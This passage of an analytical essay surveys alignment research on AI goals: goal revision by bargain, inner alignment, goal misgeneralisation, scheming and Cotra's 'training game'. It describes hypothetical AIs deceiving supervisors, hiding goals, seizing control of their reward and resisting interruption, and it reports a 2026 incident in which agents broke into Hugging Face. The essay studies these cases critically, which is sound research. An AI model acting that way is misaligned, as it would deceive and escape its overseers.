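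These exceptions follow from the same rule as goal-content integrity. According to Miller and colleagues, a rational AGI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to better satisfy its current one. Usually a change would make things worse by that measure. They argue that a change would help mainly when the AGI cares how other agents will treat it and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

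Häggström gives an example that meets all these conditions. A more powerful AI that aims to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and reads its source code. It orders the maximiser to adopt ecosystem preservation as its final goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and then destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden.

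The prisoner compares the two outcomes by counting paperclips. Refusing leads to roughly none and obeying leads to 10<sup>17</sup>, so it obeys. It can't just pretend to obey because the captor can read its code. After the change, the prisoner will no longer care about the heap, so the paperclips depend entirely on the captor. But even if the prisoner thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the captor will keep its word, obeying has an expected yield of 10<sup>11</sup> paperclips.

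Häggström notes that the example seems to fail under functional decision theory, a controversial account of rational choice whose supporters want agents to be immune to this kind of blackmail. Roughly, an agent that follows the theory would refuse because nobody gains by threatening an agent known never to give in. So even in this simple case, the experts' prediction depends on an unsettled question about what rationality is.

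The prisoner gives up its final goal in a trade made for the sake of paperclips, without ever deciding that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Totschnig's agent comes to see its old goal differently, and the theory of bargains and threats doesn't explain how that could happen.

Still, a series of such trades can leave an agent with a goal very different from its original one. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To make the alliance trustworthy, each changes its utility function to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally. The allies then unexpectedly meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. The following invented figures, in millions, show how the former paperclip maximiser might reason.

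| Choice | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by the goal it has at the time | Score by its original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the alliance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Join the alliance | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Fight the newcomer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Adopt the newcomer's goal | 0 | 400 | 200 | 0 |

At first the agent counts only paperclips, so it joins the alliance. By the time the newcomer arrives, the agent counts both products equally, so fighting scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, while surrendering scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 400 = 200. It surrenders and ends up hating paperclips, although each step was rational given its goal at the time.

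When it joins the alliance, the paperclip maximiser could protect itself by adding a condition that it will never change its goal again unless the change is also good for paperclips. It would then fight. But Miller and colleagues point out that a thumbtack maximiser won't trust its ally's new fondness for thumbtacks if another change could easily erase it.

Miller and colleagues expect that an AGI will face more or less pressure to change its final goal depending on its surroundings. An AGI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goal. One with a few strong rivals would probably make some changes. In an environment so competitive that a slightly weaker AGI dies, every survivor would give up nearly all of its original goal and adopt whatever utility function best influences its rivals, unless the AGIs could agree to limit the competition. Miller and colleagues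 present these cases as counterexamples to a strong orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal in any environment. They don't dispute the weaker thesis that each combination is possible in some environment.

Yampolskiy, one of the writers to whom Totschnig attributes the predominant view, co-authored this paper. It appeared in the same year as Totschnig's article, so Totschnig can hardly be blamed for leaving it out. But Omohundro had published his exceptions twelve years earlier, in 2008, so the charge that nobody in the field had mentioned the possibility of goal revision is wrong.

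### Would a superintelligence reconsider what it wants?

Bargains leave out the question of whether a goal is worth having. Müller and Cannon, whose objection to the orthogonality thesis Dung also answers, ask why a superintelligence should stop thinking just before it considers that question. They say that anyone who denies that reflection would help must hold one of four claims: that the AI can't reflect on its goals, that it can but wouldn't, that it would but would never revise them, or that it would revise them but not act on the result.

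Häggström rejects the first option because a superintelligence can by definition think about anything people can. He rejects the last because an AI's goal just is what it acts towards. He accepts that a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goal, though how often is an open question and may depend on how its designers built it. But he thinks that, except in situations like the one with the captor, reflection would rarely or never lead it to revise the goal, because it would judge the alternatives by the goal it already had.

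People do change their goals after thinking about them. Häggström suggests that this happens because we lack clear insight into our final goals, if we have any, and so try out different aims until one seems to fit. A paperclip maximiser has no need to experiment because its final goal is clear to it.

His explanation may weaken his own case. If people revise their goals because they can't see clearly what those goals are, then an AI in the same position might revise its goals too. A language model may be in that position, since nobody wrote a final goal into it. Goal-content integrity is a reason for an agent to protect its final goal, but it is of little use to an agent that doesn't yet know what that goal is.

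### Where a fixed goal would come from

The LessWrong question *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals* makes this complaint from within the field. The questioner had noticed that alignment posts often assume a system has a fixed final goal, which the questioner calls a wrapper, that directs all its other abilities. People don't seem to have a wrapper. Our goals often change, and we often welcome this. We became far more capable than other apes without a wrapper, so high capability evidently doesn't require one.

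The questioner accepts that an agent with a wrapper would try to preserve it, but says this "does not explain why the structure would emerge in the first place". An explanation would have to show that natural selection or AI training tends to produce such agents, and the questioner asks for examples.

An AGI without a fixed goal might be uncertain about morality, as the questioner is, and open to persuasion. People might still lose their place as the dominant species, which would be bad, but the questioner distinguishes this from an "inevitable world-ending nightmare".

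Rob Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky usually assumes that goals are unstable at first and become more stable later. Bensinger quoted a scenario in which Yudkowsky imagines a company trying to train an obedient research AI. The system's goals emerge from a series of accidents in training and self-modification, and only the final, stable version has a goal that happens to involve something shaped like a paperclip. Yudkowsky says of the paperclip maximiser, "It does not come from a paperclip factory AI." On this account, the example was about a machine whose goals changed before they settled, rather than one that takes an order too literally and sticks to it.

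Bensinger uses a story to explain why they would settle. A woman called Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and she and the werewolf want very different things. Once Alice is strong enough, she'll try to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Or the two could agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise, so that they don't constantly undo each other's work. They disagree about which goal should last, but both would prefer a stable arrangement to more fighting.

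The story works because Alice and the werewolf both care about what happens next month. A system that wants only to finish today's report has no such reason to control what it will want tomorrow. Bensinger's argument therefore suggests that unstable goals would become stable in agents with long-term aims, but it doesn't show that training will produce such agents.

Quintin Pope agreed with the questioner and thinks alignment researchers also go wrong when they treat goals as separate, well-defined things. He expects a learning system to have something closer to a range of possible values, which depends heavily on context and changes as the system encounters new situations. When its existing values give poor guidance in a new situation, the system has a reason to look for additional ones.

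Pope gives the example of a person who believes in not stealing, not killing and being nice, and who then has to choose a charity. These values don't determine which charity to choose, so the person considers utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Utilitarianism helps with that choice but conflicts with some of the old rules. The person might then limit it to certain questions, modify it, or reject it. Pope thinks most learning systems capable of having values would go through something similar, and that this process is more or less what people call moral philosophy.

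Pope and Bensinger disagree less than it first appears. Both expect sufficiently intelligent systems to work out compromises among their values until they behave as though they had a single utility function. But Pope thinks an AI's values could partly overlap with ours, and that this would preserve much of what we care about. Both rely on analogies and informal reasoning about learning systems, so neither settles how real systems behave.

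Another commenter defended fixed goals as a simplification. The commenter argued that a mind that keeps changing what it pursues will still adopt most of the usual instrumental goals, so the argument for instrumental convergence doesn't need a fixed final goal. The commenter also said that theorists study stable minds because they have some hope of analysing such minds, whereas "all analytic bets are off" if a mind might rewrite its own workings.

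This defence holds for only some of the field's conclusions. An AGI with changing goals could compete with people for resources just as a paperclip maximiser would. But the conclusion that an AGI would resist every correction, leaving people only one attempt, depends on the AGI having a goal it would try to preserve. The simplification does harm if researchers apply that conclusion to systems without such a goal.

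Another commenter guessed that so few theorists work on changing goals because the problem is harder. By this guess, repairing decision theory might take 10 to 100 "tao-years" for agents with fixed goals and 100 to 1,000 for agents with changing goals. A tao-year is presumably a year of work by someone like the mathematician Terence Tao. The numbers are not serious estimates, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, the theorists' failing was to choose the easier problem rather than to overlook the harder one.

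### A language model that asks what its goal is

Suppose developers train a language model to follow instructions and then give it long projects. To do these well, it has to work out what each task is for. If a user requests a spreadsheet to help choose a supplier, for example, the model should detect when the spreadsheet leaves out delivery times. The same habit of reasoning could lead it to examine why it follows users' instructions at all.

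According to the goal-content integrity thesis, a paperclip maximiser has no reason to replace its final goal. But an agent that is unsure what its final goal is has good reason to investigate, since it could otherwise work for years towards the wrong one. A language model with this uncertainty might conclude that it wants to help people, and that following instructions is only one way to do so. It might also arrive at a goal that would alarm its developers. If it can store its conclusions and consult them later, a single line of reasoning could affect everything it does afterwards.

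This need not happen. People can understand why they crave sugar without craving it any less, and training may make instruction-following equally hard to reason away. Developers could also monitor the model's reasoning or train it not to pursue such questions, though these would be hard to separate from the questions about purpose that make it useful. The possibility also makes revised goals harder to distinguish from learned ones, because a model that announces a new goal may have revised its goals or discovered one it has had since training.

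### How recent critics describe the field

Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that most work in AI, including current work on safety and alignment, implicitly assumes that the aim is to build tools for human goals. He doubts that a generally intelligent system would remain such a tool. Even a robot waiter would have to handle unforeseen situations, which in his view requires creativity, lifelong learning and the motivation to pursue "internally-generated goals". An agent that keeps learning may also change the values it began with. Its "factory settings" for good behaviour could fade over time, or the agent could deliberately discard them.

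He concludes that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle, and that the most we can hope for is "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. We expect roughly the same of decent people and well-trained dogs.

Minai has a good point about the usual order of work, in which developers train a very capable model, then adjust its behaviour, then test it. Tests before release reveal less about a system that will go on learning for years. But this is a complaint about methods, and his description of the field conflates what researchers want with what they expect. Someone can try to build an obedient tool while fearing that it won't stay obedient. Minai himself discusses researchers who look for emergent values in language models and others who develop ways to monitor and control AI agents. They would have little reason to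 do this if they assumed that AI systems would keep the goals people gave them.

His argument also depends partly on his definition of general intelligence. He defines it as the ability to exploit an environment in almost any situation, and explains that the agent does this "on its own behalf". Under that definition, an AGI that only served other people's goals would be close to a contradiction. The Millennium Project instead defines AGI as having goals set by humans. Neither definition is evidence of what a very capable system will do.

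Minai's remedy even relies on something like goal-content integrity. He wants developers to teach values in stages, as parents do, until violating or erasing those values becomes "mentally intolerable for the agent". If this worked, the agent would resist changes to its values much as Gandhi resists the pill. He admits that such training could fail under stress or bad influence, as it can in people.

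Some recent work doesn't fit his picture of the field. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) begins by asking "What goals will AIs have?", then explains why many different answers are plausible and tries to quantify the uncertainty. He wouldn't have needed to do this if he took the goals of future AIs as given, though one document can't show what most researchers assume.

*Positive Alignment*, by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), also criticises alignment research as a whole, and its authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that alignment researchers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build systems that help people flourish. They compare the field to twentieth-century psychology, which learned much more about mental illness than about living well.

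They do object to treating values as static. They say that the usual approach to safety builds in a fixed and culturally narrow view of what counts as harmful, and that nobody could write a complete description of human flourishing into an unchanging reward. But they are talking about the values that people try to give to AI systems. Someone could agree with all of this and still expect an AI to keep whatever goal it ends up with.

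Laukkonen and colleagues contradict the claim that the field has a blind spot about AI systems departing from the goals people give them. They describe most alignment work as an effort to avoid catastrophic misuse, loss of control and "values drift". They also mention the problem that a model may learn a different objective from the one its developers specified. They complain that researchers have focused so much on what could go wrong with AI systems that they have neglected what those systems could do for people.

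## Researchers who hold that training can produce goals nobody chose

A language model that asks what its goal is might discover one it acquired in training, which its developers never specified and it never chose. Several prominent alignment researchers think an AGI could easily acquire an unwanted goal through training, and they treat this as one of the field's main problems. The laboratory assistant learned a goal of this kind. It tries to keep its own runs going because interrupted runs received no reward in training.

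### From choosing the objective to predicting the goal

Researchers did not always see the problem this way. In May 2018 Everitt and colleagues sorted the problems in AGI safety research agendas into seven clusters, none of which covered the question of which goal a training process will actually produce. One cluster was how to get an AGI "to work towards the right goals", and another was how to build an agent that "keeps pursuing the goals we have designed it with". The other five concerned accepting correction, resisting attackers, avoiding fatal mistakes while learning, making decisions that people can understand, and the effects of AGI on society.

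The survey's examples also concern the reward people supply. Like the game-playing systems that Dung mentions, a boat-racing program went in circles because its designers had rewarded slightly the wrong thing. The remedies were mostly ways to find a better reward. A program could infer one from an expert's behaviour, as when a program learned to fly acrobatic helicopter manoeuvres by observing a human pilot. It could also learn a reward from a person's preferences between short video clips of its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues did warn that a reward learned before launch may be a poor guide to situations the agent meets much later. This is close to the problem of learned goals, but the warning concerns the reward people supply, not what the agent comes to pursue in response.

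A year later, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked what goal a trained system would itself pursue. They described *outer alignment*, making the training objective capture what the programmers intend, as the "traditional problem". To this they added *inner alignment*, making the goal a system learns match the objective it was trained on, which remains a problem even if the training objective is perfect.

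Researchers had raised this worry before the 2019 paper. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues mention earlier work on "optimization daemons", a term that came out of discussions of humans and evolution and that they wanted to replace because they found it misleading. So some specialists were already discussing learned goals by 2018, but a survey could describe the field's main problems without them. If the critics mean this kind of goal, their claim was much closer to the truth in 2018 than it is now, although some people had mentioned the possibility even then. The 2019 paper was four and a half years old when Cyras answered the Futurium post in January 2024.

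A milder complaint from inside the field lasted longer. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith wrote that this topic had received "comparatively little direct public attention" relative to its importance, and named the work of Hubinger and his collaborators as the most notable exception. His topic is narrower than learned goals in general, on which he lists several other papers. He was complaining that researchers had done too little work on a known danger, which is a different accusation from the one on Futurium.

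### How two goals can earn the same score

Apart from some crude preferences, such as a penalty on large parameters, training selects for behaviour and not directly for the goal behind it.

Hubinger and colleagues express this in two lines:

θ\* = argmax<sub>θ</sub> E[O<sub>base</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub>)]

π<sub>θ</sub> = argmax<sub>π</sub> E[O<sub>mesa</sub>(π | θ)]

θ stands for the system's parameters, π for its behaviour and E for the expected value. O<sub>base</sub> is the objective the developers train on, and O<sub>mesa</sub> is the objective the system itself pursues. The lower line describes a system that always behaves in the way that best meets its own objective. This is a simplification, since real systems make mistakes. The upper line describes training, which picks the parameters whose behaviour best meets the developers' objective. The system's own objective affects this choice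 only through how the system behaves. If two such objectives lead to the same behaviour on every training task, the selection described in the upper line doesn't favour either.

Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and earns a point whenever it reaches a door. In training, every door happens to be red, so the agent might learn to reach either doors or red things. Suppose the developers train the agent in 1,000 mazes, then test it in 100 new ones where the doors are blue and each maze also contains a red chair.

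| What the agent has learned to pursue | Points in 1,000 training mazes (red door, nothing else red) | Points in 100 new mazes (blue door, red chair) |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | 1,000 | 100 |
| Red things | 1,000 | 0 |

The developers could not have detected the problem from the training scores. In the new mazes, the agent that pursues red things goes straight to the chair, because it has kept all its skill at solving mazes and uses that skill for something nobody wanted.

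Developers can make training more varied, but each new batch of mazes rules out only the goals that lead to different behaviour in those mazes. If the developers add ten mazes with blue doors and red chairs, the agent that pursues red things scores only 1,000 out of 1,010, and training now favours the agent that pursues doors. But an agent that pursues the largest upright rectangle in sight still scores 1,010, and will continue to until a maze contains a large painting.

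Sometimes the training data show what the reward is for, but training still can't use that information. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns a reward when the lamp lights up. An observer could tell from the delay that the reward is for the light, not the press. But an agent that wants presses and an agent that wants light will both press the button as often as they can. Because they earn identical scores, training exerts no pressure to turn one into the other.

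### What tips training towards one goal

If the scores don't settle which goal an agent learns, one influence is simplicity. Neural networks, which include language models, tend to fit simple patterns to their training data, and a network's design affects which patterns are simple for it. For example, a network may represent "red" more easily than "door". Hubinger and colleagues argue that many more unintended goals than intended ones fit the training data, so some unintended goal will usually be simpler than the intended one. Critics dispute whether we can learn anything about which goal training will produce by counting the possible goals.

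The amount of computation a goal requires also influences which goals training produces. Humans want food and dislike pain, and both helped our ancestors to have descendants. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that stubbing it slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about its toes directly would take much less computation. A trained system might likewise come to pursue things that usually go with a high score, because it then doesn't have to work out the connection each time.

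Training improves a system in small steps, so it tends to produce parts that are useful on their own before parts that are useful only in combination with others. To pursue a stand-in for the training objective, a system has to understand how its actions affect the stand-in. To pursue the objective itself, it may also have to understand how the stand-in relates to the objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suspect, in what they call an informal argument, that a system will first become good at pursuing stand-ins and only later, if ever, come to pursue the objective itself.

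They illustrate the results with cleaning robots that all do well in training. One robot's goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible, so it learns to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another's goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner, and it eventually starts vacuuming the soil from a potted plant. A third wants as little stuff as possible to exist. It cleans only because it mistakenly believes that this destroys the dirt, and it stops once it learns otherwise. After months of reliable cleaning, this would look like goal revision to its owner, but the robot has only corrected a belief and still has the same goal.

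Hubinger and colleagues also compare training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. This comparison is perhaps the best-known illustration of the problem. They call it an "evocative analogy" that shows such a mismatch can happen, and say they don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

### Why training would produce a goal at all

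The maze example assumes that the agent pursues something. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without pursuing anything, because its designer had already found a good shape. Training can likewise make an image classifier accurate without giving it an aim. Hubinger and colleagues use *optimiser* only for a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well by an objective represented inside it.

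They think that training is more likely to produce optimisers when the tasks vary a lot, and give a simple model to show why. Training can do only a limited amount of selecting, P, which they measure in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options. Training can spend all of this on ready-made habits, divided among N different kinds of situation. Or it can spend part of it, f(x), on finding a system that does x bits of selecting for itself whenever it meets a situation. The total amount of selection in each situation is then:

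(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that P is 1,000 bits, and that finding an optimiser that can do 20 bits of selection itself uses 500 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, habits alone provide 1,000 / 10 = 100 bits for each and the optimiser provides 500 / 10 + 20 = 70, so habits do better. With 100 kinds, habits provide only 10 bits for each and the optimiser provides 25. The two are equal at 25 kinds, and beyond that the optimiser does better.

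The figures here are invented, and Hubinger and colleagues say the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". One is that every kind of situation needs a completely different strategy. The conclusion is still worrying for anyone who wants to build an AGI, because a system that can do most intellectual work has to deal with a huge variety of situations. Partly for this reason, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that many specialised systems might be safer than a single general one.

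Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a looser standard. A system has a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours, even if it has no separate, identifiable search procedure. They say it is an open question how far existing networks do this. Their argument requires only that it become much more common, which they expect because planning makes good use of limited data and is important in long tasks. A later revision of the paper adds evidence from researchers who took apart transformers, the type of network used in most language models, and found internal objectives and a simple procedure for optimising them.

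This step matters because future systems that act mainly from habit could still make harmful mistakes in new situations, but they wouldn't work out new ways to achieve the wrong thing. Carlsmith assumes that the systems he discusses make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. He does this to keep two debates separate, and warns that the assumption isn't innocuous.

### Bad objectives and bad lessons

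*Goal misspecification* means giving a system an objective that poorly represents what was wanted. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated robot claw that researchers trained to grasp a ball, using scores from people who watched through a camera. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball. The people mistakenly gave it high scores for this, and it learned exactly what the scores rewarded.

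*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when every score is correct. The system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations, as the maze agent does when it pursues red things. Ngo and colleagues cite an example from Langosco and others in which agents were rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key always made sense. When keys outnumbered boxes, the agents still collected keys they couldn't use.

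A system can also fail in a new situation by becoming incompetent. Ngo and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation because the same remedy can have opposite effects. For example, a planner might predict the results of its actions and then judge how good each result would be. Improving its predictions will make it more useful if they were poor, but more effective at achieving something nobody wants if its judgements are wrong.

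These researchers expect systems to learn whichever goals go most consistently with high scores, and they give three reasons why those might include unwanted goals. First, people may make the same scoring mistake across many tasks. For example, if they often reward answers that match their own false beliefs, a system may learn to be convincing instead of truthful. Second, a system may learn a goal tied to the scoring process itself, such as increasing the number a supervisor records, even if every score is correct. Third, an unwanted goal may accompany high scores by coincidence or because it helps achieve them. Many tasks require money or other resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring them.

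In the last possibility, an instrumental goal could become a final one. A system might start out gathering resources only because its tasks require them. After enough training, it might seek resources even when it has no task. The behaviour in the two stages would look the same at first, but a better instruction would stop it only in the earlier stage.

A system can learn good goals along with bad ones, and the good ones might prevent serious harm. Ngo and colleagues are wary of relying on this. They imagine a system whose goals are to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours and it can think of many ways to make money, some of the most profitable will meet its standard of honesty but not ours.

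They also respond to the hope, familiar from the dispute over the orthogonality thesis, that a highly capable AGI would understand what its developers really wanted and adopt that as its goal. They argue that the model "does not select goals by itself" because training selects them, favouring high scores and simplicity whether or not the result is desirable.

A learned goal would hardly count as the system's own by the standards of autonomy that Wheeler and Totschnig discuss, because the system didn't arrive at it by thinking. Training supplies the goal, and the system reasons from it.

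### How far ahead a learned goal looks

Ngo and colleagues think learned goals may extend well beyond training. OpenAI trained a language model called InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French, so it had apparently learned something more general than obeying in English. Ngo and colleagues suggest that goals might extend in the same way to longer periods and larger projects. Similarly, people evolved to seek the approval of those around them, and some now seek it from millions of strangers. This matters because a system that wants influence over the next century is much more dangerous than one that wants to produce a tidy report by Friday.

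InstructGPT shows that a system can apply a learned pattern more widely than it did in training. The example is encouraging, because its developers would have been glad to see it follow instructions in French. But it doesn't show that the pattern will be harmful, or that a system trained on short tasks will start to pursue distant results. Ngo and colleagues give further reasons to expect broad goals, such as that "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". In the rest of their argument, they assume that capable systems will have some goals of this kind.

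Carlsmith examines the jump to distant results more closely. He uses *episode* for the period over which training actively pushes a model to care about consequences. Suppose that developers score the laboratory assistant every Friday on that week's work, and that nothing which happens later affects its score. Wanting the group's research to succeed over the next ten years would then be a *beyond-episode goal*. He describes three ways the assistant might acquire one:

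1. It comes to care about the ten-year success of the research before it understands that it is in training. The goal survives because it usually leads to good work by Friday. Once the assistant understands training, the goal gives it a reason to score well deliberately.
2. It understands training first and picks up the ten-year goal afterwards, for reasons that have nothing to do with training.
3. It understands training, and training then pushes it towards a ten-year goal because an assistant with such a goal would try harder to score well.

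On the third path, the goal exists because it raises scores, but the assistant pursues high scores only because of the goal. Carlsmith sees a serious difficulty here. Training works through tiny adjustments, so each one between an assistant that thinks about Friday and one that schemes for a decade would have to improve the score slightly. He doubts that every adjustment would, but he can't rule it out.

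The other two paths require only that a long-range goal arise naturally. Carlsmith finds this plausible because goals don't come with time limits by default. But training penalises an assistant that sacrifices its short-term score for later benefits, at least until the assistant understands training well enough to hide its priorities. Developers can look for such sacrifices and penalise them more often. They also have commercial reasons to train models on long projects, such as making money for a company over the next year, which could make the problem worse.

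Carlsmith thinks a long-range goal is only one possible result of training. Training might also produce a model that pursues exactly what the scoring rewards, one that pursues the reward itself, or one that has learned some other goal and ignores the scoring. Any of these could be dangerous. He worries most about schemers, which perform well in training to gain power later, because they have the strongest reason to hide their goals.

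### When every goal leads to good behaviour

In the maze, two goals earned the same score because all the doors happened to be red. Cotra's 2022 scenario, *Without specific countermeasures*, describes a situation in which goals could look alike no matter how varied the training was. In it, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks, such as programming, writing novels and forecasting, and people score much of the work. Because Magma wants Alex to do scientific research, including research on AI, Alex has to understand how developers train models, and it can apply this knowledge to itself.

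The people who score Alex sometimes make mistakes. Cotra asks the reader to imagine the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably score higher by hiding the discovery. Modern supervisors also have false beliefs, and Alex will notice some of them. Doing whatever earns the highest score, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", will then score higher than being honest. If Magma somehow removed every such case, honesty would only score equally well.

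Once Alex understands its training, almost any ambitious goal gives it a reason to play the training game. Alex might want to understand the universe, do tasks quickly, pursue something that people would find incomprehensible, or even help humanity. Whichever of these goals it had, it would behave the same way in the laboratory and earn the same scores. A helpful Alex that refused to mislead its supervisors would score lower, so training would tend to change it. Cotra thinks a wish to help people is more likely than a random goal because it would have raised Alex's score early in training, but so would many other drives.

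More varied mazes can show whether an agent wants doors or red things, but they can't distinguish between two agents that both want to pass the test and know what it is. Magma could catch Alex misbehaving and give it a low score, but this might teach Alex only to wait for a safer opportunity. The argument is weaker if Alex is honest out of habit, or if honesty is simpler for a network to learn than calculated pretence. Cotra had heard such arguments and found them unconvincing. She thinks it would be risky to rely on training being powerful enough to produce such a capable model but too weak to make it dishonest when dishonesty would benefit it.

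Inner alignment alone would not save Magma, because the training objective also has to be right. If Alex learns to pursue the reward itself, its goal matches the training objective. But once Alex is powerful enough, it can get the most reward by taking control of whatever determines its rewards and keeping people away from it. Cotra would count this as generalising well, because Alex would be doing in the outside world what it had learned to do in the laboratory.

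### How sure they are

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues were certain that existing systems didn't produce dangerous optimisers, but said it was unknown whether future systems would. Ngo and colleagues say that AGIs could learn harmful goals unless people make a substantial effort to prevent it. They say they can't predict in detail how such systems would gain power, but they consider deploying them an unacceptable risk.

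Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is "more likely than not", given three assumptions: that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that the kind of training Alex receives is enough to produce AI that transforms the world, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She finds the assumption about training plausible. She makes the other two to see what would happen without a special effort to prevent a takeover, not because she believes them. She says she isn't confident even in this limited conclusion.

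Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance that a model somewhat better than humans would perform well in training in substantial part to gain power later. The estimate assumes that the model has coherent goals, understands its situation, and was trained with standard methods on long, realistic tasks. He says he is "pulling a number from my gut" and considers the analysis more valuable than the number. His figure is compatible with Cotra's, since it excludes the version of Alex that takes over because it wants reward.

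Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic. He argues that developers can train a system only in situations where its mistakes won't kill everyone, so its good behaviour has to carry over to much more dangerous situations on the first try. He thinks a superintelligence with good goals is possible in principle, and that people with a textbook from a century in the future could perhaps build one in six months. But he doesn't think anyone is on course to build one without that textbook. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, brought the argument to general readers, so it is harder now than in 2018 to say that only specialists have heard of it.

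Cotra predicted in her scenario that evidence from real systems might not settle these disagreements, because both sides could cite the same behaviour. An incident in July 2026 suggests that she was right. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated, and Cotra announced their finding that the agents had developed what she called "a universal cheat". METR judged in its August 2026 report that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Training may have taught them to care about scores for their own sake, as Cotra imagined with Alex. But agents that only wanted to complete the assigned test would also have had a reason to find out how it worked.

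## Research programmes that try to predict, shape or avoid an AI's own goals

Without an account of where an AI's goals come from, researchers can only guess what the agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted. Several research programmes offer such an account, but they disagree about whether the most important source is the developers' written instructions, the scores an AI gets in training, human writing, or code that nobody has written yet.

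### Forecasting what a future system will want

The most direct attempt at prediction is the *AI Goals Forecast*, which Kokotajlo wrote for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is about Agent-3, an imagined AI system of 2027. About 200,000 copies of it do research inside the company that built it. They can work for weeks at a time, although most of the training tasks were far shorter. Other programs score nearly all of the training, sometimes by comparing Agent-3's work with the company researchers' written instructions.

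Kokotajlo sorts Agent-3's possible goals into six groups. He and two colleagues, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, then each estimated how likely each group was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour.

| What the AI might pursue | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The written instructions | They may play a large part in training | Training may reward breaking them, for example by only seeming honest | 25% | 5% | 40% |
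| What the developers intended | A capable AI can tell what they meant | It may understand an intention without adopting it | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | Some values are easier to train than others | An AI with a wrong goal may not think in terms of the instructions at all | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or a high score | Training corrects whatever scores lower | People rarely obsess over their own reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
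| Things that usually go with high scores, such as knowledge or resources | Many such things fit the training, and people seem to learn goals this way | The intended goal also goes with high scores | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | Most possible goals belong here | It is hard to explain why an AI would learn any particular one | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals at once. The forecasters describe these numbers as extremely uncertain guesses. But none of the forecasters gives the developers' intended goals more than a 40% chance of featuring prominently, so they don't assume that an AGI will pursue the goals people give it.

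Of the six groups, the forecasters disagree most about reward. Kokotajlo thinks Agent-3 is as likely as not to care about it, while Larsen puts the chance at 5%. The case that an AI will care about reward is like Cotra's argument about Alex, that training will change an AI whenever pursuing something other than reward lowers its score. But such conflicts might be too rare to matter in a finite amount of training. *What goals will AIs have?*, a forum version of the forecast, tentatively names the researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Leike as supporters of the reward hypothesis.

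An AI might also have a mixture of goals. In a weighted mixture, it balances two goals all the time, like someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity. The forecasters' estimates of the chance of this range from 40% to 90%. In an if-else mixture, it pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in others. Kokotajlo compares this to a person who thinks of themselves as an altruist and spends nearly all their time on their career, but would make a large sacrifice to save a drowning child. All three forecasters put the chance of an if-else mixture at 80% or more. An AI like this would be hard to test, because the testers might never create the circumstances that bring out its other goal.

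### Putting intended values in writing

Written instructions are developers' most explicit attempt to choose a model's goals. In Kokotajlo's account, developers write down some of their intentions, people or programs use the text to score the model's behaviour, and training adjusts the model to score higher. Each step can go wrong.

If the text says "Always be honest", that doesn't settle whether a true but misleading answer is acceptable. Training might favour a loose interpretation because it might help the model finish its tasks and please whoever scores them.

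Or suppose the text includes an instruction to act in the best interests of humanity, while most of Agent-3's training consists of programming for its company. Agent-3 might ask whether this work is good for humanity and conclude that the company ought to slow down. The developers would probably treat that as a bug and continue training. Even if they didn't notice, asking such questions would leave Agent-3 less time for its tasks. Kokotajlo thinks training would probably encourage it to believe whatever convenient story let it keep working. It would still be following the instruction in some sense, but not as its writers intended.

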